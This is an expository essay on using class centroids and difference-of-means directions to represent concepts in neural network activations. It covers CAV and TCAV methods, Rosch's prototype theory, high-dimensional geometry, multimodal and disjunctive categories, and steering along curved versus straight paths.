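# When a class average misrepresents a concept: mixed, context-dependent and ad hoc categories in neural networks

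## What a class centroid is and what it is used for

A class centroid is the arithmetic mean of a category's examples. In research on neural networks, each example is a vector of numbers that a network computes internally when it processes an input. The mean of the vectors from fifty photographs of striped things, for example, is commonly used to represent the concept "striped". Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks work internally, use such averages to check whether an input contains a concept, to explain a network's decisions and to change its output. Psychologists in the 1970s described human categories in a similar way, by a central tendency called a prototype.

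The average takes little computation, needs few examples and often works well, especially when the examples form one compact group. Many categories don't form such a group. Some have several separate groups of members, some have a membership rule containing "or", some are united only by a goal their members serve (things to save from a fire), and some change with context. How much this matters depends on what the average is used for.

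### Activations, centroids and concept directions

A neural network processes an input in layers, each of which computes new numbers from those of the layer before. The list of numbers that one layer computes for one input is an activation, written $h$, and it is a point in a space of $d$ dimensions. In ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, the activation after the last convolutional layer has 100,352 dimensions (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025, *FastCAV*). A language model computes a separate activation for every token (a word or piece of a word), so getting a single activation for a whole text requires pooling them, for example by averaging.

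Studying a concept also requires a concept dataset. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) use stripes as a running example. An analyst gathers photos of striped objects as examples and random photos as non-examples, runs both sets through the trained network and records the activations at one chosen layer. The network needs no retraining, and "striped" need not be among the labels it learned. Some of the paper's experiments used only 30 images from a search engine.

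Write $h_1^+,\dots,h_n^+$ for the activations of the examples and $h_1^-,\dots,h_m^-$ for those of the non-examples. The two centroids are

$$\mu_+ = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i^+, \qquad \mu_- = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} h_j^-,$$

and the difference of means is the vector that runs from one to the other:

$$\delta = \mu_+ - \mu_-.$$

Unlike a centroid, which is a location, $\delta$ is a direction with a length. Subtracting $\mu_-$ removes whatever the two sets have in common, such as the fact that all the inputs are photographs. The choice of non-examples therefore helps define the concept. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) distinguishes a bipolar comparison, such as positive against negative sentiment, from a unipolar one, such as positive sentiment against its absence. The two can give different vectors for the same positive examples. When the data come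 in matched pairs (the same sentence with and without the attribute), $\delta$ also equals the average difference within pairs.

A concept activation vector, or CAV, takes another route to a direction. Kim and colleagues train a linear classifier to tell the activations of examples from those of non-examples. The classifier's boundary is a hyperplane, the set of points where $v\cdot h + b = 0$, and the CAV is the vector $v$ at right angles to it. With logistic regression, one of the usual choices, training looks for the $v$ and $b$ that minimise

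$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\log\sigma(v\cdot h_i^+ + b)\;-\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j}\log\bigl(1-\sigma(v\cdot h_j^- + b)\bigr),$$

where $\sigma$ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The difference of means depends on the data only through the two centroids. The classifier's direction also depends on how the activations spread around them, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that it can therefore separate the classes better where their means separate them poorly.

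Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical linear classifier, shows how the two vectors can differ. Its direction is proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, a table of how the dimensions vary together within each class. Suppose there are two dimensions, and striped and unstriped photos differ on average only in the first, so $\delta = (1, 0)$. If the two dimensions have equal variance and a correlation of 0.8 within each class, $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ is proportional to $(1, -0.8)$, about 39 degrees away from $\delta$. The classifier gives the second dimension a negative weight because that dimension is correlated with the noise in the first, so subtracting a multiple of it cancels some of that noise. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that the two directions coincide when both classes are Gaussian (bell-shaped in every direction) with equal spread in all directions.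 They call these assumptions strong, but their method, which computes the direction from means alone, gave results similar to those of a trained classifier and ran about 46 times faster on average.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, measured which vector lies closer to the truth. They inserted concepts into images themselves, for instance a timestamp printed on photographs of skin lesions, so that each image existed with and without the concept and the difference between its two activations gave the true direction. Across all 13 convolutional layers of an image classifier called VGG16, on three datasets, the difference of means aligned better with that true direction. The classifier's vector was better at separating images with the concept from images without it. Pahde and colleagues draw the natural conclusion that the choice should depend on the task. (They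 call the difference of means a "pattern-CAV", and Schmalwasser and colleagues also file theirs under CAVs. The narrower usage, in which a CAV is always the normal to a trained boundary, keeps the two apart.)

Good separation does not show that a CAV has captured the intended concept, either. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained a classifier to detect a concept such as horses, collected horse-free photos that it mistook for horses, and trained a second classifier with those photos labelled as horses. Averaged over 148 concepts, the second classifier reached 74% accuracy on the real task without ever receiving a correct example, compared with 81% for the first and 50% for guessing. Much of the accuracy evidently came from things that tend to accompany the concept. A difference of means can have the same problem, because it includes anything that accompanies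 the examples more often than the non-examples.

### How TCAV turns a direction into an explanation

Kim and colleagues wanted CAVs in order to answer questions such as "do stripes matter when this network recognises zebras?" Their procedure is called TCAV, for testing with concept activation vectors. Take a photo $x$ of a zebra and its activation $f(x)$. Let $g_k$ be the rest of the network, which turns that activation into a score for the class $k$, "zebra". Now move the activation a tiny step along the CAV, scaled to length 1, and see whether the zebra score goes up or down. The rate of change is the directional derivative

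$$S(x) = \nabla g_k(f(x))\cdot v.$$

The TCAV score is the share of the class's inputs for which this rate is positive:

$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}.$$

If the zebra score rises for 80 out of 100 zebra photos, the TCAV score is 0.8. Only the sign of the change matters, so a small rise counts as much as a large one.

Any set of images produces a vector, even a set chosen at random. To guard against meaningless CAVs, Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times with fresh random photos, and keep a result only if a statistical test shows that the scores differ reliably from 0.5. On two well-known image classifiers, the results that passed included the reassuring findings that red mattered for fire engines and stripes for zebras.

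The test checks that a score is stable, which is weaker than checking that the vector points the right way. Pahde and colleagues built a two-dimensional case with a known answer. The model's weights were $(1,-1)$ and the concept lay along $(1,1)$. Their dot product is zero, so the concept had no effect on the model's output. The difference of means correctly gave a sensitivity of zero, regardless of the direction of the irrelevant variation in the data. The classifier's CAV tilted away from that variation, and the measured sensitivity changed with the tilt.

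### Prototypes and family resemblance

Psychologists had their own reasons for representing a category by an average. People treat some members of a category as better examples than others. They rate a chair as a better example of furniture than a radio, for instance, and they make such ratings reliably. This graded quality is called typicality. *Family Resemblances* (Rosch and Mervis, 1975) started from this observation, which conflicts with the traditional view that a category has a definition and everything that meets it is equally a member.

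Rosch and Mervis hypothesized that the typical members of a category are those that share the most features with its other members and the fewest with members of other categories. They drew on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that the things a word covers may be related like members of a family, where each shares some features with some of the others but few or no features are common to all.

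To test it, they took six categories (furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing) with 20 items each, and had 400 students list attributes of the items, with 20 students per item. Each attribute was weighted by the number of items in the category that had it, and an item's family resemblance score was the sum of its attributes' weights. The rank correlation between this score and typicality ratings collected earlier from other people ranged from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons. The five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, and the five least typical had two. For fruit, the counts were 16 and zero. An indirect test also supported the other half of the hypothesis. The more typical an item was, the less strongly people assigned it to any competing category.

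These correlations are very high, but they concern familiar noun categories and attributes that people wrote down. They don't show how people learn or use a category. Rosch and Mervis say that they are describing structure and offer no model of mental processing, and Rosch repeats the warning in a chapter on the principles of categorisation. Rosch and Mervis also object to defining a prototype solely as an average of attributes, and allow broader senses, such as the members with which people compare a new item. A stored average is therefore one interpretation of the prototype in their results. Central tendency is also not the only source of typicality, since closeness to an ideal can matter too in categories that serve a goal.

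### Two facts about the mean

Two pieces of algebra explain why the centroid turns up in both fields. The first concerns distance. Take any candidate point $c$ to represent activations $h_1,\dots,h_n$ with mean $\mu$, and split each deviation into two parts, $h_i - c = (h_i - \mu) + (\mu - c)$. Square and average. The cross term vanishes because deviations from a mean sum to zero, which leaves

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \|h_i - c\|^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \|h_i - \mu\|^2 + \|\mu - c\|^2.$$

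Only the last term depends on $c$, and its minimum is zero, at $c = \mu$. So the mean is the point with the smallest average squared distance to the members. It may not have the smallest average unsquared distance. For example, the mean of 0, 0 and 9 is 3. The average squared distance is 18 from the mean and 27 from the point 0, but the average unsquared distance is 4 from the mean and 3 from the point 0. The derivation also does not guarantee that any member is near $\mu$.

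The second fact concerns similarity. A dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and it is a common measure of how alike they are. Because it is linear, the average can move inside it:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i x\cdot h_i = x\cdot\Bigl(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i h_i\Bigr) = x\cdot\mu.$$

Comparing a new item $x$ with every member and averaging the results therefore gives exactly the same number as comparing $x$ once with the centroid, so this calculation doesn't require storing the individual members.

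The family resemblance score is an example of this. If each item is a row of numbers, with a one for each attribute it has and a zero for each it lacks, the dot product of two rows counts the attributes the items share. An item's score is the sum of its dot products with all 20 members, including itself, which equals 20 times its dot product with the centroid. (Rosch and Mervis also tried weighting attributes by the logarithm of their frequency, which breaks the exact identity but hardly changed the correlations.) Similarly, since $x\cdot\delta = x\cdot\mu_+ - x\cdot\mu_-$, scoring an item against the difference of means $\delta$ gives its average similarity to the examples minus its average similarity to the non-examples. This is close to the two-part hypothesis of 1975, with activations in place of attribute lists.

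People understandably treat family resemblance and closeness to the centroid as one thing, and for squared distance the two are equivalent. Substituting $x$ for $c$ in the first identity shows that the average squared distance from $x$ to the members is its squared distance to the centroid plus a constant. With cosine similarity, which ignores the length of vectors, the two are equivalent only if one scales every member to length 1 before averaging.

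Exemplar models in psychology compare new items with stored members and keep no average. They typically use a similarity function that falls off exponentially with distance, such as $s(x,h) = e^{-\|x-h\|}$. Because this function is not linear, an item's average similarity to the members generally differs from its similarity to their centroid. Suppose a category has two members on a line, at 0 and 10, so that its centroid is at 5. An item at 0 coincides with one member and is far from the other, so its average similarity to them is about 0.5. An item at 5 is five units from both, so its average similarity is $e^{-5}$, or about 0.007. The centroid has the smallest average squared distance to the members, but its average exponential similarity to them is about 74 times lower than that of either member.

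The error from replacing a class's members with their centroid depends on how spread out the members are. If every member lies within a distance $r$ of the centroid, then by the triangle inequality, any item's average similarity to the members is within a factor $e^{r}$ of its similarity to the centroid. For $r = 0.1$, the error is at most about 11%, and for a tight group the replacement is harmless.

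### Describing, detecting and steering

Researchers give the centroid, or a direction computed from it, three different jobs, and each needs something different from the category.

Prototype theory suggests using the centroid to describe a typical member. For this use, the centroid must be a plausible member itself, or at least lie where members are common, so the category must be densest around its middle. Rosch and Mervis found evidence of this for their categories. People rated how similar the items were to one another, and a scaling program turned the ratings into a map. An item's family resemblance predicted how close it lay to the map's centre, with correlations between 0.89 and 0.95. Whether a network's activations for a category are also densest around the middle has to be checked case by case.

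Members of a class can be detected even if they don't lie close to the centroid. The usual detector computes $h\cdot\delta$ and compares it with a threshold, which divides the space in two with a flat boundary. It works if members fall mostly on one side and non-members on the other, however scattered the members are. A detector that accepts whatever lies close to the centroid has a stricter requirement, because the members have to fit inside a ball that keeps non-members out. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on hundreds of concepts in two language models from Google's Gemma family, with 144 training texts per concept and deliberately confusing negative examples in the test set. The difference of means was among the best detectors.

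Steering means adding the direction to activations while the network runs,

$$h' = h + \beta\,\delta,$$

with $\beta$ setting the strength. Every activation gets the same shift, wherever it starts. That is a lot to assume: that one displacement leads towards the category from every starting point, that the direction carries the concept and little else, and that the shifted activation is still one that the later layers can process normally. The middle assumption already fails for some everyday concepts. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, found that "beard" and "necktie" get overlapping directions in networks trained on celebrity photos, because both mostly occur in pictures of men. Adding a necktie to a face may then add a moustache too.

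The same vector can be useful both for detecting a concept and for steering a model. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the mean over all emotions. (Up to a factor of 170/171, this is a difference of means with the other 170 emotions as non-examples.) They then removed directions that vary strongly in emotionally neutral text. The resulting vectors identified passages about the corresponding emotion in unrelated documents. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read descriptions of certain activities raised its preference for them by an average of 212 Elo points, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. Elo ratings, also used in chess, are computed here from pairwise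 choices.

But a method that detects a concept well may not steer well. When Wu and colleagues tested how well methods produce concepts, asking for the concept in the prompt beat every method that intervenes on activations, including the difference of means. TCAV depends on both abilities, because it trains a vector to detect a concept and then bases its explanation on the effect of an infinitesimal steering step along that vector.

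## How an average can resemble none of its members

The centroid of a category is the point with the smallest average squared distance to its members, but it may not be near any of them. Three different arrangements of activations can cause this. The members may form a single round cloud in many dimensions, in which case nothing is wrong. They may form separate clusters, with the mean in the gap between them. Or they may lie along a curve that bends around the mean. The centroid's distance from the data isn't enough to tell these arrangements apart.

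### One round cloud

Suppose the activations of a category follow a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and vary independently, with the same standard deviation $s$, in each of $d$ dimensions. The squared distance from a member to the mean is a sum of $d$ squared deviations. Each of them averages $s^2$, so

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\mu\|^2 = d\,s^2,$$

and a typical member lies about $s\sqrt d$ from the mean. The standard deviation of the sum is $s^2\sqrt{2d}$, which means that the distance itself varies by only about $s/\sqrt 2$, however large $d$ is. Almost all members therefore lie in a thin shell around an empty middle. The lecture notes *Gaussian Annulus Theorem* give the general statement for $s=1$: at most a fraction $3e^{-c\beta^2}$ of the distribution lies outside the range from $\sqrt d-\beta$ to $\sqrt d+\beta$, where $c$ is a fixed constant.

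Some Llama language models have activations with 4096 dimensions. With $d = 4096$ and $s = 1$, members lie 64 from the mean, give or take 0.7. Two members lie about $\sqrt{2d}$, or 90.5, from each other, because their deviations from the mean are independent and the squared lengths of those deviations add. The mean is therefore closer to every member than members usually are to one another, yet practically no member lies within 60 of it.

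The density is highest at the mean, where it is $e^{d/2}$ times higher than at a typical member. But density is an amount per unit of volume, and in 4096 dimensions there is hardly any volume close to a point, so hardly any members are near the mean.

In this case the centroid is atypical only in length. The average squared length of a member is $\|\mu\|^2 + ds^2$, but the centroid's squared length is $\|\mu\|^2$. If $\mu$ has length 64 and $ds^2 = 4096$, members have a length of about 90.5. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) confirmed the thin-shell pattern in eighteen language models and found that their behaviour depended on the direction of activations, not their magnitude. The models also rescale activations at every layer. A centroid that is only too short may therefore do little harm. It lacks what is peculiar to each member, which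 averaging is meant to remove.

### Two clusters with a gap between them

Now split the category into two equally large round clusters, each with spread $s$, whose centres are a distance $D$ apart. The mean is the midpoint. The two clusters have the same profile in every direction at right angles to the line between their centres, so whether the midpoint is a peak depends only on the density along that line. At position $t$, measured from the midpoint, it is proportional to

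$$e^{-(t-D/2)^2/2s^2} + e^{-(t+D/2)^2/2s^2}.$$

The slope is zero at $t=0$ by symmetry, and the second derivative there has the same sign as $D^2/4 - s^2$. The midpoint therefore changes from a peak to a dip between two peaks once $D$ exceeds $2s$, in any number of dimensions.

Ray and Lindsay (2005), in *The topography of multivariate normal mixtures*, proved a more general version for clusters that share a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of any form. Two peaks are possible only if $(\mu_2-\mu_1)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_2-\mu_1) > 4$, and even then the smaller cluster may have no peak if the cluster sizes are very unequal. By their formula, the smaller cluster must contain about 19% of the members to have its own peak at $D = 3s$, but only 1.3% at $D = 4s$.

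Checking whether the centroid is farther from the members than they are from one another can't detect such a gap if the check uses all pairs of members, because the centroid will always pass. For any set of points, the average squared distance between two members drawn at random is exactly twice the average squared distance from a member to the mean (and slightly more than twice if the two must be different).

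Suppose, then, that the researcher somehow knows which members belong to the same cluster and compares the centroid with those pairs only. The average squared distance from the midpoint to a member is $D^2/4 + ds^2$, and between two members of the same cluster it is $2ds^2$. The first exceeds the second only when

$$D > 2s\sqrt d.$$

For $d=4096$ and $s=1$, two peaks appear once the centres are more than 2 apart, but the distance check detects nothing until the centres are more than 128 apart.

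At $D = 20$, well inside that range, each centre is ten standard deviations from the midpoint, so the clusters hardly overlap, and the density at the midpoint is about $4\times10^{-22}$ of its value at either peak. Yet members lie on average 64.8 from the midpoint, compared with 64 from the centre of their own cluster. The average distance between two members is about 90.5 if they belong to the same cluster and 92.7 if they don't. A plain distance check therefore misses most two-peaked categories, including ones whose clusters could be separated almost perfectly along a single well-chosen direction. The variance along the line between the centres is 101, against 1 in every other direction, so plotting the members along the direction of greatest variance would immediately show two groups.

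When clusters have different shapes, the number of peaks in their mixture can differ from the number of clusters, and even a strong central peak doesn't have to be at the centroid. Ray and Lindsay give a two-dimensional example with two equally large, elongated clusters, one centred at $(0,0)$ and long horizontally, the other centred at $(1,1)$ and long vertically. Their mixture has three peaks. The tallest is near $(0.95, 0.05)$, where the clusters cross, and the density there is almost nine times the density at the mean, $(0.5, 0.5)$.

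### Effective dimension

The thresholds of 2 and 128 assume equal spread in all 4096 dimensions, and real activations vary far more in some directions than in others. A common summary is the participation ratio, which Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, uses as a measure of effective dimension. If $\lambda_i$ are the variances along the principal directions,

$$\text{PR} = \frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

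The participation ratio (PR) equals $d$ when all the variances are equal and 1 when a single direction has all the variance. It also replaces $d$ in the shell calculation. The standard deviation of the squared distance to the mean, divided by the average squared distance, is $\sqrt{2/d}$ for a round Gaussian cloud and $\sqrt{2/\text{PR}}$ for an uneven one.

The measured effective dimension is much smaller than the nominal width. In small language models with 768 dimensions, Oskin found a participation ratio of about 10 in the middle layers and 70 or more at the last. Guda set aside the directions most closely tied to the next predicted token and used the participation ratio to count the main directions in what was left, finding between 28 and 64 out of thousands, depending on the model and the prompts. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports a larger figure for a related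 quantity, finding that what one layer of Llama adds to the activation is concentrated in about 500 to 800 of the 4096 dimensions. Results also differ on how dimension changes with depth. Oskin's measure rises towards the last layers, while a different measure fell in preliminary experiments in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025). The effective dimension therefore has to be measured for the model, layer and data in question.

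If all the variance within each cluster is spread equally over 40 directions, and the centres differ along one of them, the two thresholds become $2s$ and $2s\sqrt{40}$, about $12.6s$. The range in which a distance check fails is much narrower, though still wide enough to matter. In general the thresholds are $2\sqrt{\lambda_u}$ and $2\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i}$, where the $\lambda_i$ are the variances within a cluster along its principal directions, and $\lambda_u$ is the variance along the line between the centres, assumed to be one of those directions. Even when the effective dimension is low, two subtypes can be clearly separate but almost undetectable from distances if they differ along a direction in which members otherwise barely vary.

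### Weekdays on a circle

The mean can also lie in a gap when the members form a ring rather than separate groups. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) give the best-known example in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many directions, only a few of which are active at a time, and grouped the directions that pointed in similar ways. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, one group contained the days of the week, arranged in order around a circle, and another contained the months.

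The circle affects the models' answers. Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral completed 31 correctly and Llama 29. The researchers then replaced one day's position on the circle with another's and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping the entire activation did. They also tried positions throughout the plane, inside and outside the circle, and concluded that the angle encodes the day.

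For seven equally spaced points at distance $r$ from the centre, the mean is the centre, by symmetry. It is $r$ from every day. Neighbouring days are

$$2r\sin(\pi/7) \approx 0.87\,r$$

apart, so the centroid of "day of the week" is farther from Monday than Tuesday is. It has no angle, and so it doesn't stand for any day. (Days further apart are about $1.56r$ or $1.95r$ from each other, so averaging over all pairs would again hide the problem.) The centroid can still be useful for telling weekdays from other words, but it fails as a description of a typical weekday.

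Engels and colleagues found that activations for the names of the days alone look like seven clusters, at the corners of a heptagon with nothing in between. But phrases such as "very late on Monday" produced activations shifted along the circle towards the next day. The model can therefore produce activations between the corners, whereas nothing comparable fills the middle of the circle.

### What happens on a straight path across the circle

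Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested what a model does with activations in the middle. They asked Llama 3.1 8B simple questions about weekdays, months, letters and people's ages, such as "What is four months after January?", and recorded its activations at layer 28. They reduced these to 64 dimensions, averaged the activations of prompts with the same answer, and drew a smooth curve, a cubic spline, through the centroids. The curve was a loop for weekdays and months and an open arc for letters and ages.

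They did the same with the model's outputs. Each output is a probability distribution over the possible answers, and these distributions also formed loops and arcs. Distances along the activation curve closely matched distances along the output curve. Straight-line distances between the same activations matched the output distances less well, and when the concept was age, they hardly matched at all.

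Wurgaft and colleagues then steered the model from one centroid to another in 50 small steps, either along the curve or in a straight line, replacing the activation at each step. On the way from Monday to Thursday along the curve, the probability moved smoothly through Tuesday and Wednesday. On straight paths it jumped between answers that aren't neighbours, which they call "teleportation". Near the midpoint, unrelated tokens sometimes received more probability than any of the answers. This is plausible because the midpoint of a straight path between two days that are three steps apart is only $0.22r$ from the centre of the circle.

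They measured how natural the outputs were by adding up the distances between the outputs on each path and the curve of natural outputs. The table lists this total, called the energy, next to the correlations.

| Task | Correlation of distances, along the curve | Correlation of distances, straight line | Energy, curved path | Energy, straight path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
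| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Some of this advantage is built in because the fitted curve passes through the centroids of the days in between, so the curved path includes activations already known to go with those answers. A second experiment is less open to this objection. Wurgaft and colleagues started from a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it, without requiring them to lie on the activation curve. The paths they found followed the activation curve better than a straight line did, with an $R^2$ of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays and 0.47 against 0.24 for ages.

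The pattern also appears outside calendar words. In a small video model that predicts the position of a car on a hill, straight-line distances between activations had a correlation of 0.06 with distances along the output curve, and halfway along a straight path the decoded picture showed a blurred car. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes a similar failure in a language model whose predictions follow a bell curve. Steering with a difference of means moved the centre of the predictions from 300 towards 700, but when the centre reached 500, the predictions were much too spread out.

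All of these concepts have a known order, and the model's output displays them directly. Wurgaft and colleagues point out that they haven't tested abstract concepts such as refusal or sycophancy, for which nobody knows what the curve would be, or whether there is one. (A follow-up, *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026), recovers the curve from data without labels.) Their method relies on centroids throughout. Averaging over all prompts whose answer is Wednesday works well, but averaging across different answers causes problems.

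### What "off-manifold" can mean

Researchers often describe points such as the centre of the weekday circle as off-manifold. A manifold here is the region that natural activations occupy, often a curve or surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. A point is off-manifold if natural activations are absent there or very rare, and the difference between absent and very rare matters a great deal.

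Under the strict definition in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025), an edited activation intended to represent a class is "divergent" if it lies outside the class's support, the set of places where the class's natural activations can occur. A Gaussian has some density everywhere, so the support of the two Gaussian clusters is the whole space. No point is therefore divergent, including the midpoint, where the density is $4\times 10^{-22}$.

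The same definition gives the opposite result with real prompts. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved that, with probability 1, a steered activation matches no activation that any prompt produces.

The proof goes roughly as follows. A model has a finite vocabulary and context window, so it has finitely many possible prompts and finitely many activations at a given layer. The squared distance between a steered activation and a natural activation from a different prompt is a function of the model's parameters. If the model is built from suitably smooth functions, this distance function is real-analytic, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set of parameters with no volume. Mishra and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing one setting of the parameters where it isn't zero. Because there are only finitely many pairs, a model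 that starts from random parameters has probability zero of producing any match, and a finite number of training steps doesn't change this. The argument extends a result from *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, that different prompts almost surely produce different activations. It covers steering vectors computed as a difference of means from at least two prompts on each side.

The theorem covers only exact matches, which limits what we can conclude from it about averages. The activations that prompts produce are finitely many points, which fill no volume, so even a random nudge of a billionth of a unit would move an activation to a point that no prompt reaches. In this strict sense, nearly every edited activation is off-manifold, whether the edit ruins the model's output or has no detectable effect. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close steered activations come to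 natural ones, and what happens at low numerical precision, where exact matches could occur.

The experiments give some indication of how close steered activations are to natural ones. In three small models, a search through the vocabulary recovered the original prompt from its natural activations, but for steered activations it failed at the first token every time. Picking the nearest available token at each position mostly recovered the original prompt, even with strong steering. High-dimensional geometry makes this less surprising. If a steering vector is nearly at right angles to the differences between natural activations, adding it increases the squared distance to every natural activation by about the same amount, so the nearest one stays the nearest.

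A looser test is whether the point lies in the convex hull of the class, the region covered by all weighted averages of its members. Grant and colleagues suggest projecting edited activations onto this region as one way to avoid unnatural effects. The test is useless for a centroid, such as the centre of the weekday circle, because a centroid is a weighted average of the members and always passes.

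Another example from Grant and colleagues shows why passing may mean little. They built a tiny circuit that gives a positive score to members of class A. The class has two kinds of member, $[1,0,1,0]$ and $[0,1,1,0]$, which score 0.25 and 0.5 through different units. Their centroid, $[0.5,0.5,1,0]$, scores exactly zero, so the circuit doesn't classify the average of class A as a member of class A. Adding the difference of means to members of class B does produce positive scores, but for one of the two kinds of B, this works only by activating a unit that is inactive for every natural member of either class.

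The notion of "off-manifold" is therefore useful only as a matter of degree, which depends on how rare natural activations are near a point and how much that rarity matters to later layers. Work on steering already tends toward this view. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that the validity of a model's output falls smoothly as steering moves activations away from the manifold, and *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) trains a model to move them back.

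However, an edit's distance from the nearest natural activation is a poor test, on its own, of whether the edit works by the right mechanism. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, so Liu and Chen could tell exactly which edits produced the expected answer through a hidden pathway. They then scored how well distance picked out those edits, using the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success above a sound one. Guessing scores 0.5. Distance never scored above 0.62 on any task, and on a task about gendered pronouns it scored between 0.21 and 0.46, which means the misleading edits in that task tended to be closer to natural activations than the sound ones.

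Checking whether units in later layers left their natural range worked much better, scoring from 0.82 to 1.00, as long as the pathway pushed individual units out of range. When every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. Liu and Chen planted these pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits relied on units outside their natural range. But a centroid can be an unnatural combination of ordinary values. For example, both coordinates of the centre of the weekday circle are well within the range of real days, but no day has both.

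## Categories with several groups or an "or" in their rule

Spoons tend to be either large and wooden or small and made of steel. *SUSTAIN*, by Love, Medin and Gureckis, uses them as an example of a category with two groups, whose average lies between the two and describes neither. Such a category is multimodal, meaning that its members' activations (or, here, their features) have more than one density peak. But the definition of a spoon contains no "or", because a spoon is a shallow bowl on a handle, whatever its size and material.

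A category is disjunctive when its membership rule joins different conditions with "or". Its members can still form a single group. Suppose a school promotes every pupil who scores at least 40 in mathematics or at least 40 in languages, and marks in both subjects cluster around 60. The promoted pupils form one group centred near 60 in both subjects, and their average describes them well. A fare discount for passengers "under 12 or over 65" is also disjunctive, but the passengers who qualify form two separate groups. Their average age might be 40, an age at which nobody qualifies.

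The number of peaks depends on the network, the layer and the inputs, so it has to be measured. The category's rule stays the same across all of these, but whether it contains an "or" depends on the vocabulary. "Brother or sister" covers the same people as "sibling", which needs no "or". An "or" in a concept's description is therefore weak evidence about its activations, because the network may have a single feature for the whole category.

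In the data, a word with two unrelated meanings can look like a single category with several groups. Activations for "bank" may form two clusters, one for rivers and one for money, but these are two categories that share a spelling. Counting peaks can't distinguish this case from the spoons. Wooden and steel spoons do the same job, while the two kinds of bank have nothing relevant in common. An analyst should therefore always separate the two meanings of "bank", but splitting the spoons is worthwhile only for some purposes.

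Family-resemblance categories, like those of Rosch and Mervis, have no feature common to all members, but they don't have to contain several groups. A simple version requires at least two of three features. The rule can be written with "or" (A and B, or A and C, or B and C), but counting the features gives the same result, and counting is a linear operation. If 1 means that a feature is present, the members are 110, 101, 011 and 111. Their centroid is (0.75, 0.75, 0.75), and the nearest member is 111, which has all three features, so the average represents this category well.

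### Two toy cases

Put members at $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$ and non-members at $(0,0)$, so that the rule is "high on the first dimension or high on the second". The members' centroid is $(1,1)$, which matches no member. The difference of means $\delta$ is also $(1,1)$, because the non-members' centroid is the origin. The scores are

$$(2,0)\cdot\delta = 2,\qquad (0,2)\cdot\delta = 2,\qquad (0,0)\cdot\delta = 0,$$

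and any threshold between 0 and 2 separates the classes perfectly. A bad description can therefore be a good detector. The detector does have to use the direction. The centroid is $\sqrt2$ from each member and also $\sqrt2$ from the non-members, so distance from the centroid is useless here.

More groups don't change this in principle. With $k$ equally large groups, each 2 units from the origin along its own axis, the difference of means still gives every member the same positive score. Measured along that direction, however, the members are only $2/\sqrt k$ from the non-members. That is 1.41 for two groups but 0.2 for a hundred, so the same amount of noise does more damage. (If the groups are unequal in size, the direction also favours the larger ones.)

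Adding an equal number of non-members at $(2,2)$ changes the rule to "one or the other but not both", known as exclusive or. The non-members' centroid moves to $(1,1)$, where the members' centroid already is, so the difference of means is zero. The usual diagram centres the square on the origin, with members at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ and non-members at $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, so both centroids are $(0,0)$.

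No other direction works either. Suppose some $v$ and $b$ made $v\cdot h+b$ positive for both members and negative for the non-members. Adding the two members' values cancels the $v$ terms and leaves $2b>0$. Adding the non-members' values in the same way gives $2b<0$, which is a contradiction.

In real data, the difference of means would rarely be exactly zero. With 100 examples drawn at random from each class, sampling error alone gives it a length of about 0.2. Once an analyst scales it to length 1, it looks like any other concept direction.

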